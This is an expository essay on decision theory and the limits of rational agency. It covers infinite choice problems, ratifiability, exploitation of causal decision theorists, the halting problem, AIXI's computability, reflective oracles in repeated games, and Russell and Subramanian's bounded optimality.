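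We can also stop requiring the agent to do well in every environment. Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) considers agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis still compatible with their experience. If there are finitely many possible environments, all deterministic, such an agent must eventually act optimally, because each failed prediction rules out at least one of them. It could still choose hell in Hutter's two-environment example, since both environments look equally promising at first. To avoid that, theorists often assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Bayesian agents can then learn to act optimally if they become far-sighted enough, but Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed for such worlds may fail catastrophically in ours.

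If the definition covers only some environments, the choice of which ones to include becomes part of the standard. Dominitz and Manski connect this choice to intelligence. They think an intelligent decision maker considers a realistic set of possibilities, without ruling things out on no evidence or treating things as possible despite good evidence against them. By that standard, the agent with the dogma is not very intelligent, nor is one that keeps jumping off buildings in case it can fly. But Dominitz and Manski admit that "realistic" needs a definition as much as "intelligent" did.

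## Does every decision problem have a right answer?

Suppose we could agree on which possibilities are realistic and how likely each one is. An agent could then calculate the expected utility of every option, but there might still be no right choice. In some problems, every option is worse than some other option. In others, deciding on an option gives the agent a reason to think a different one would be better. Philosophers disagree about whether there are *rational dilemmas*, situations in which every available option is irrational.

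### Name a number

Suppose you can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, and you value every extra dollar equally. Whatever number you name, a higher one would have been better. *The number choosing game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from a similar game that no agent can be perfectly rational, if perfect rationality means always choosing the option with the highest utility. The post imagines beings who can name a number of any length without penalty. Limiting the prize doesn't guarantee a best choice either. If you can name any decimal below 100, 99.99 is better than 99.9, 99.999 is better still, and so on.

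Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) describes the philosopher John Pollock's version, which involves time. His EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. If you live forever too, it is always better to open the bottle tomorrow than today. But if you always wait, you never drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it on the first day.

*Satan's Apple* comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) values the first piece at ½, the second at ¼, the third at ⅛ and so on, and expulsion at −10. Satan makes the offers faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes.

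Eve gains by taking the first piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and still gains the extra apple. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten.

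If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, this reasoning fails because it assumes that there is a best combination. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her choice to dressing for a party. If your green trousers are better than your other trousers whatever else you wear, then your best outfit must include them. There is always a best outfit when the number of outfits is finite, but Eve has infinitely many combinations and none of them is best. So she can't conclude that she should take a piece just because it would improve any combination.

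When the offers come one at a time, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve ought to take every piece if she is certain that what she does now won't influence her later choices, even though this will get her expelled. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on Eve's behalf. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser. This argument depends on CDT, which Arntzenius and colleagues accept. An adviser who followed EDT and thought the others were like him would have a reason to refuse.

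### Good enough, or bound in advance

An obvious response to the number game is that any enormous number will do. Choosing an option because it is good enough is called *satisficing*, and Meacham adopts a satisficing rule for problems with no best option. If expected utility has an upper limit, the agent may take any option within a tiny distance of it. If there is no limit, the agent may take any option above some huge threshold. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker discusses a genie who will grant you any level of well-being you name. He reports that many philosophers find it obvious that you can rationally pick some arbitrarily high level, and adds that you might still want as much as possible and settle for less only because there is no maximum.

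The threshold is arbitrary, since someone who stops at a billion could have had a billion billion with no more effort. Arntzenius and colleagues think "pick a large number" is useful advice when utility has an upper limit, because a large number gets you close to it. When there is no limit, they suggest that we stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Asking for two years of life, for example, is better than asking for one. That seems right, but such a ranking has no top, so it doesn't identify an ideal agent.

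Eve could avoid expulsion if she could *bind* herself at the start to take, for example, the first million pieces and no more. Planning to stop wouldn't be enough, because after a million pieces she would still gain by taking another. The commitment would also have to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later offer, independently of the others, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many pieces. Even with binding, no plan is best, because she could always have committed to taking one more piece.

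Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent who can't bind herself may end up badly off without being irrational. Meacham rejects this excuse for CDT. CDT itself implies that Eve would do better to follow a rule that takes only the first hundred pieces, so it doesn't recommend following CDT here. He also shows that the excuse would help EDT more than CDT. An agent that follows EDT does badly when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, but could avoid this by binding itself before it saw them. An agent that follows CDT couldn't use the same remedy if the predictor had made the prediction before the agent was born.

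Satan's Apple may also weaken the argument that money pumps reveal irrational preferences. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that someone could pump money out of an agent like Eve, even though her preferences have no obvious fault. If neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves her problem, being exploitable doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

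Another response is to deny that such problems are possible. No real agent can name numbers of unlimited length or make infinitely many choices in two minutes. A comment on *The number choosing game* points out that limiting the length of an agent's output removes the problem, because the agent then has finitely many options. This is enough for engineering purposes. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on infinite cases "craven" and would accept it only as a last resort, because its only purpose would be to protect the theory.

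Finally, we could accept that rationality sometimes requires more than anyone can do. Tucker attributes this view to the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who holds that if there is no best option, any choice is irrational. The view has the advantage of keeping the simple rule that a rational agent never knowingly takes less than it could have. But it implies that people are irrational for failing to do the impossible, and, unless irrationality comes in degrees, that someone who asks for one dollar is no more irrational than someone who asks for a trillion.

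### Death in Damascus

A problem can also arise when an agent has only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay where he is or go to Aleppo, and he will live if Death looks for him in the wrong city. But Death is good at predicting where he will be. Whichever city the man chooses, his decision is evidence that Death will be there and that he would be better off in the other city.

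In 2007 Andy Egan described a similar case that most people find easier to judge. Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath in the world. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he is sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100, and leaving things as they are at 0. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, the value of pressing under CDT is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so it seems he should press. Yet if he presses, he is a psychopath and will die. Under EDT, the value of pressing is therefore −100, so he should leave the button alone.

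In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, then Egan's cases don't either. But someone who decides to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem still thinks, after deciding, that taking both is better than taking one, whereas Paul would change his mind as soon as he decided to press the button.

Richard Jeffrey introduced a test that captures this difference. An option is *ratifiable* if it has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on it. If we calculate expected utility as CDT does, two-boxing passes the test, but neither Damascus nor Aleppo does. Pressing the button also fails. Not pressing fails because if Paul decided not to press, he would be even more confident that he wasn't a psychopath, and pressing would look even better.

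Tossing a coin can help the man in Damascus. If Death can't predict how the coin will land, letting it decide gives the man an even chance of survival, and he has no reason to prefer either city while he is committed to the toss. But an agent may not have a coin, or may be penalised for using one.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms suggested treating deliberation as a gradual process. As the agent compares its options, it becomes more inclined towards the one that looks better. It treats this inclination as evidence, revises its probabilities and compares the options again. Deliberation ends when the agent reaches an *equilibrium*, where further thought no longer changes anything.

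Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, applies this to another of Egan's cases. You are aiming a gun at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. People without the lesion always hit. Of the people who shoot, 75 per cent have the lesion, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who don't shoot.

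If you think you are 28 per cent likely to shoot, your probability of having the lesion is 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.3. Shooting then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so you become more inclined to shoot. But the more inclined you are to shoot, the more likely it is that you have the lesion.

| Probability that you will shoot | Probability that you have the lesion | Expected utility of shooting |
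|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.625 | −2.5 |

The equilibrium is at 0.60, where shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. Shooting looks better below that point and not shooting looks better above it, so deliberation moves you back to 0.60.

Joyce (2011) uses this to answer Egan in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. He argues that, under CDT, you should use all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause, including evidence from your own inclinations, before you act. Acting on your first estimate would be like asking for another card in blackjack before looking at your face-down card. Schwarz similarly thinks that Paul should become undecided about the button, and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

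This is a good reason not to press the button straight away, but it doesn't settle what Paul should do once he has finished thinking. Joyce holds that in equilibrium an agent may rationally choose either option, even if it knows that it will regret its choice. On this view Paul may press the button, although he is certain that only a psychopath would. Arntzenius (2008) agrees that deliberation can end without favouring one option, but he thinks the regret counts against the rationality of the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should end in a choice.

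J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed choosing the option that comes closest to being ratifiable. If Paul decided to press his button, pressing would be worth 100 less than not pressing, whereas if he decided not to press, not pressing would be worth at most 10 less than pressing. Their proposal therefore implies that Paul shouldn't press, which is what most people think. In Joyce's version of the shooting case, it recommends shooting, because shooting falls short by 5 and not shooting by 7.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that, given that the agent takes it, has better prospects than any other.

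### Two boxes for a dollar each

Someone who can predict an agent's choice in an unstable problem may be able to make money from the agent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example called the *adversarial offer*. A seller has two boxes that cost $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75 per cent accurate. The buyer has no coin or other source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

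Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, respectively, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. Under CDT, the buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so he expects at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 from one of them. He buys that box for $1 and expects to gain at least 50 cents.

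But whichever box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing money. The seller receives $1 and pays out an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents per sale to her. An agent that follows EDT buys neither box and loses nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn this into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT, buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

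The usual causal reply to Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrationality, is less convincing here because the buyer could have bought nothing. Causal theorists might say instead that nobody can predict a good decision maker well enough, but the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer will still expect at least $1.05 from one of the boxes, while she pays out about 95 cents on average. And if the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

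Giving the buyer a coin can protect him, but not if the seller can see him toss it and then empties both boxes. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because no option still looks best once he has decided on it. If he decides on one box, he thinks the other is more likely to be full, and if he decides to buy neither, he thinks both probably are. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help if he remains predictable. When he is equally inclined toward each box, each seems to have an even chance of containing $3, so both look worth buying, but the one he buys is still worth only 75 cents on average.

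A causal theorist could defend paying on Monday by arguing that decisions made at different times may call for different calculations. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT's advice changes once it is too late to influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict, and on Tuesday as something to decide.

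The buyer would avoid paying the 20 cents if he followed the plan he would have liked to commit to on Monday. This rule doesn't protect him from the original offer, where there is only one decision. It can also make trivial events matter. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following the rule would take one box if, before the predictor examined it, it had to decide whether to eat a peppermint, because at that point it would have wanted to commit to taking one box. Without the earlier decision, it would take both.

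The most promising reply is to let the buyer consider several sets of probabilities, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is. If he judges each purchase by the set least favourable to it, he won't buy either box. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since taking both is better on every set of probabilities. This keeps the central idea of CDT, but the buyer no longer maximises ordinary expected utility.

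### What a definition would have to give up

The number game is a problem for evidential, causal and functional decision theorists. If a rational agent must always take the best option, nobody can satisfy the definition in that game, because it has no best option. We could require agents to take the best option only when there is one, but that would leave the definition incomplete. A threshold for "good enough" would fill the gap, but it would make the definition relative to an arbitrary number.

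The adversarial offer is a harder problem for causal theorists than for others. If they require choices to be ratifiable, a predictable buyer has no rational option, so their definition can't be satisfied. If they drop that requirement, their definition is unstable, because the buyer will pay on Monday to avoid following it on Tuesday. Judging each purchase by the least favourable probabilities avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide which sets of probabilities the buyer should consider.

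Giving up completeness for infinite cases would make little practical difference, since no physical machine will have to choose among infinitely many options. But it wouldn't resolve the adversarial offer, where the buyer has only three.

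## Can a computer be perfectly rational?

An agent can have two options, one of them right, and still have no reliable way to tell which it is. Suppose someone shows you a computer program and asks whether it would ever stop if it ran on a machine with unlimited memory. You win $100 if you answer correctly. This is easy for many programs, but one program might check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To be sure of the answer for that program, you have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is true.

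If a rational agent is one that always takes the option that is in fact best, it will win this prize whichever program we show it. We could then use it to solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program, whether it ever stops. Work that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no program can do this. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
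2. Write a program D that uses H to find out whether D itself will stop. (There are standard ways to give a program access to its own code.)
3. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is therefore wrong about D.

So no computer can be perfectly rational in this sense, however fast it is and however long it runs. For some programs, it will answer wrongly or never answer.

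For any single program, some computer gives the right answer, since either a machine that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be correct. No machine, though, can be right about all programs. The definition "take the option that is in fact best" is complete here, because one of the two answers is always correct, but no computer can satisfy it for every program.

### Acting well without knowing the answer

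Jill, the doctor with three drugs, wasn't irrational for not knowing which drug was the cure. We could likewise judge a computer by how well it acts on its uncertainty about whether a program stops. Suppose a correct answer now wins $1, a wrong answer loses $9, and the agent may decline to answer. If it is 80 per cent confident that the program stops, answering "it stops" is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $9 = −$1, so it should decline. If it is 95 per cent confident, the same answer is worth 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $9 = $0.50, so it should answer. The halting problem doesn't prevent a computer from doing these calculations.

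The difficulty is explaining where the 80 per cent comes from. The laws of probability, as usually interpreted, require an agent to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth. A program's code determines whether it stops, just as arithmetic determines the product of two large numbers, so an agent that obeyed these laws would already know whether the program stops. We need different rules for uncertainty about mathematics. Logical induction provides some, but it barely constrains an agent's initial beliefs.

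The halting problem therefore rules out a computer that is always right, but not one that handles its uncertainty well. Nobody has yet specified exactly what that requires, and the answer probably depends on how long the agent has to think.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

AIXI, the agent that gives more weight to simpler environments, needs more than a computer can provide because its prior covers so many programs. Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how much more in *On the Computability of AIXI*. A computer with a halting oracle could solve the halting problem for ordinary computers, but not for computers that have such an oracle. That would take a more powerful, second-level oracle, and so on for each higher level. The table shows how many levels of oracle AIXI needs if it cares about an infinite future but gives less weight to later rewards.

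| Version of AIXI | To find a best action | To find an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 2 or 3 levels | 2 levels |
| Revised definition | 1 or 2 levels | 1 level |

(The minimum levels hold for particular choices of the reference machine.)

The original definition counts reward only from futures in which the agent survives forever, which is harder to check than whether a program stops. Leike and Hutter's revised definition avoids this by counting rewards as they arrive. Ties cause the other difficulty, because ever more accurate estimates of two equally good actions can keep changing which one looks better. An agent that always switches to the better-looking action may never settle on either. An agent that only needs to be within ε of the best can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better.

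One level of oracle is a natural place to draw a line. The problems a computer could solve with one halting oracle are exactly those that are *limit computable*, meaning an ordinary program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one. The halting problem is an example. We start with the answer "it never stops", run the program, and change the answer if it stops. This method is eventually right about every program, but while the answer is still "it never stops", we generally can't tell whether it is final.

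Leike and Hutter propose that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach would be useless for guiding practical research. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the same proposal. This requirement excludes AIXI as originally defined but allows the revised version that is within ε of the best. It also allows the agent that always wins the halting prize, and supports Soares and Fallenstein's view that it is acceptable for a definition to require a halting oracle.

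This is a reasonable minimum for "satisfiable in principle", but it is weak because it doesn't limit how long a program can be wrong. A program that gets the right answer in the limit may first be wrong for longer than the age of the universe.

### Two programs playing matching pennies

A computer faces another obstacle when the right choice depends on what another reasoning agent will do. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins $1 if they differ. Binmore (1987) argued in *Modeling Rational Players* that perfectly rational players can't all be Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer that can run any ordinary program. A perfectly rational player who knew exactly how its opponent worked should be able to predict the opponent's move and choose the best reply.

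Suppose a program M plays as the matcher. It reads its opponent's code and is supposed to give the best reply to any opponent. We can defeat it with a mismatcher N that reads M's code, computes what M will show against N, and shows the other side. Whichever side M shows, it should have shown the other one. If M never answers, it hasn't chosen a best reply either. This is the halting argument again, with N in place of D.

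M still can't play perfectly if it chooses at random, because N can calculate M's probabilities from its code and show the side that M is less likely to choose. M then wins at most about half the time, even though N's choice is fixed and the best reply to it would win every time.

The result depends on the game. Suppose two people want to meet, and each uses a program to choose between the station and the park. Anyone whose program never produces an answer ends up at the station. A program that runs the other person's program and copies its choice always gives a best reply. If two such programs face each other, each waits forever for the other's answer, so both people end up at the station and meet.

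Binmore's argument shows that no program can give the best reply to every other program in matching pennies, but it leaves open whether a program can play well against the opponents it is likely to meet. A program with more computing power can often predict one with less. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) models agents with limited computing power and finds that a slight difference in power can let them reach an equilibrium, while equally powerful agents may keep adjusting to each other. If agents are allowed to use less power than they have, matching pennies has no equilibrium in this model.

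### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Players usually can't see each other's code, so they have to learn about each other from their actions. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players will learn to predict one another. Their play will then come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Kalai and Lehrer called the condition on the prior a *grain of truth*.

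The condition is hard to meet because the opponents are also working out best replies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where it is met. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one of the same strategies is a best reply. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that same set.

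Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why the set can't include every strategy. For any forecasting method, some opponent shows heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. The players therefore need a smaller set. To keep the sets fair, Nachbar requires that the same rules determine both players' sets, that the sets include trivial variations such as swapping heads and tails, and that if they include a strategy that randomises, they also include a deterministic version of it.

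He proves that no such set works in repeated matching pennies and many other games. Either the players can't learn to predict every opponent in the set, or some player has no best reply in it. Suppose the matcher's best reply is a deterministic strategy *s* in the set. The strategy that runs *s* and then shows the opposite side is a trivial variation, so the mismatcher's set includes it. The matcher would lose every round against it. If the matcher could learn to predict this opponent, it would change its play, so *s* could not be a best reply to its beliefs.

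For example, if players consider only strategies up to some level of complexity, and their beliefs let them predict all of those strategies, then any best reply to those beliefs has to be more complex than that level. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* describes a related problem with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best reply that an automaton can play, but finding that reply may take a more powerful machine. Nachbar claims only that caution about what the opponent might do doesn't guarantee that players will predict one another, not that they will probably fail.

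### When exact rationality prevents prediction

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' priors or learning rules. Their players repeat a game like matching pennies for prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. Each payoff is a known number plus a small random amount, which is drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. Only the player who receives that payoff knows the random amount.

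For players who care only about the current round, the argument is as follows:

1. If the matcher is sure to show heads and the mismatcher predicts this, the mismatcher will show tails. If the matcher predicts that, she will show tails instead. So they can't both predict well if both choose with certainty.
2. At least one of them must therefore randomise. An exactly rational player does this only if both sides have exactly the same expected utility.
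3. Suppose matching on heads is worth 1.01 to the matcher, matching on tails is worth 1, and not matching is worth nothing. She is indifferent only if her forecast gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 49.75 per cent.
4. After any number of rounds, there are only finitely many histories on which she could base a forecast. The chance that one of these forecasts exactly fits her randomly drawn payoffs is zero.

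At least one player therefore makes a bad forecast in every round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, as long as they learn only from observed actions and the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough. With probability one, some player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. In this case bad forecasts needn't occur in every round, but according to the published abstract they occur "a positive fraction of the time". An outside observer may still see regularities, such as each player showing heads about half the time over many rounds.

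The theorem depends on the players taking even the smallest advantage. In the example, if the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, the matcher expects 0.505 from heads and 0.5 from tails. If the matcher also tosses a coin, she expects 0.5025, which is 0.0025 less per round than she would get from heads. Two players who accepted such losses could toss coins forever and predict each other's probabilities perfectly. So the result is a serious problem for a definition that requires exact optimisation, but much less of one for an engineer, who would rarely care about a loss that small.

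### An oracle that may toss a coin

Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with a device called a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. An agent can ask it whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. (If the program might never produce an output, the oracle also has some freedom in how it treats the missing probability.)

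This freedom to randomise avoids the contradictions that ruled out M and H. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

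In matching pennies, each player can use the oracle to compare their two options. When the options are equally good, the oracle answers at random, which makes the player choose at random. Each player can therefore predict the other's probabilities but can't exploit them.

A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself, and then do the opposite. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, by describing a search for it. The search lists all questions and, at stage k, tries answers to the first k of them. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps, rejects any set of answers already shown to be inconsistent, and backtracks if it gets stuck. The answers eventually converge on those of a reflective oracle.

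With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to a wide range of priors over the set. In a known game repeated forever, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this set come close to a Nash equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied the missing proof.

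This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the assumptions differ. The set includes randomising strategies that have no deterministic version in it, which violates one of Nachbar's conditions. It also excludes the arbitrary random payoffs that Foster and Young use. When the players need to randomise, the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value.

If players don't know what game they are in, a bad prior can still keep them from learning. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who repeats heads, heads, tails forever against an opponent who always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the time and could win every time by always showing heads. Neither player changes, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any change would probably lead to hell, meaning the lowest possible reward forever. Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and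 the probability that each is within ε of a best reply approaches one.

### Whose oracle?

All of these players have to consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each asks the oracle whether the other will keep right with a probability greater than one half, then keeps right if the answer is "yes" and left otherwise. An oracle that always answers "yes" is consistent, because both drivers then keep right, and so is one that always answers "no", because both then keep left. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may crash, even though both oracles are reflective and both drivers choose the best reply to the answer they received.

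Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for one agent that uses an oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in this way for their self-predicting agents. Each agent considers hypotheses that describe a whole universe, including the agent itself, and these hypotheses include all computable universes. The agents have a grain of truth, so they can form consistent predictions about one another even though each is predicting the others' predictions. They eventually play what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices are related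 to the others'. These beliefs become accurate about what happens, but they can stay wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealised agents could set a "gold standard" for learning among several agents. They show that agents can reason about equally capable agents without contradiction, which Binmore's argument might lead one to doubt. But the standard is not an absolute definition of rationality, because it depends on the choice of oracle as well as prior. The choice of oracle alone can determine whether perfectly rational drivers keep left or right.

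## What is the best a limited machine can do?

Most agents have no oracle and little time, but they still have to choose. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that a theory of rationality should start from this fact and replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power it actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits him with naming this programme *bounded rationality*.

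Simon mostly studied agents that satisfice, meaning they search until they find an option that meets a preset *aspiration level* and then stop. Suppose a booking agent checks hotels one at a time, and the hotels' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The agent's score is the quality of the hotel it books minus 0.2 for each check. The best aspiration level is then 8. Once the agent has found a hotel of quality 8, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being better, by 1 on average, so another check adds an expected 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in quality, which equals the deduction for checking. An agent that kept searching for the best hotel in the city would usually lose more points to checks than it gained in quality.

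Working out the aspiration level takes time too, though. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) accept that Simon's work describes many real agents well, but they don't find a general account in it of how a limited agent ought to decide. They compare four standards such an account could use.

| Standard | What the agent has to do | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment | Play the best move without using up the clock |
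| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when it began to think | Find the best move, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late |
| Metalevel rationality | Use the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Examine exactly those continuations that lead to the best move it can find in time |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that its machine can run | Run the program with the best average results under tournament rules |

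Perfect rationality in this sense requires expected utilities to be available instantly, though it doesn't require the agent to know all the facts. Shannon's method of searching the whole game tree is calculatively rational, but a program that used it would lose on time before it finished searching.

### Deciding how long to decide

Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality, is an obvious candidate because it accounts for the time and computation that thinking takes. But it requires an agent to choose which calculations to carry out, and this choice is often harder than the original decision. An agent that thinks about how long to think should presumably also consider how long to spend on that question, and so on without end.

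Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, raised a related worry in 1967. Under the standard theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

Programmers usually stop the regress by setting a fixed limit. For example, they might tell a chess program to look no more than eight moves ahead. This often works well, but it gives no reason to think eight is better than seven.

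Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging whole programs on their results. The rules a program uses to control its own thinking are part of the program, so the agent doesn't have to justify them while it runs. The time those rules take affects the results. A program that spends too long planning its calculations will score badly, and so will one that never plans them.

### The best program for the machine

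Their definitions differ only in what the agent's designer may choose from. An *agent function* f is what we have been calling a policy, and "do nothing yet, still thinking" counts as an action. If **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, V is the average utility that an agent obtains across them. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

where "argmax" means the choice that makes V as large as possible, and f ranges over all agent functions. A bounded-optimal agent on machine M runs the program

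l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**)

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. That is an enormous number but a finite one, so at least one of them must have the best average result at chess. Nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian therefore work out much smaller cases. In one, a machine has three rules for choosing an action, much as a mail sorter might have three ways of reading a postcode. A rule's quality is the expected reward from following it. Rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds to run, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. A program runs one or more rules in order. At the deadline, the machine follows the highest-quality rule it has finished, or gets no reward if it has finished none.

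Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. Rule 3 finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on its own. The table also covers a deadline known to be 8 seconds, and a random deadline with a machine that runs twice as fast.

| Program | Random deadline | Deadline of 8 seconds | Random deadline, double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
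| Rule 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Rule 3 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.455 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With the random deadline, rule 2 alone and rule 1 followed by rule 2 both reach 0.25. No other sequence does better, and the highest-quality rule does worse. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, rule 3 is best. On the faster machine, where the deadline is random again, no program does better than rule 3.

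Running several rules in sequence can be strictly better than running one. In a simulated mail-sorting facility with forty neural networks to choose from, the best sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second than the best single network, with no extra computing power, when mail arrived at the rate that was best for both.

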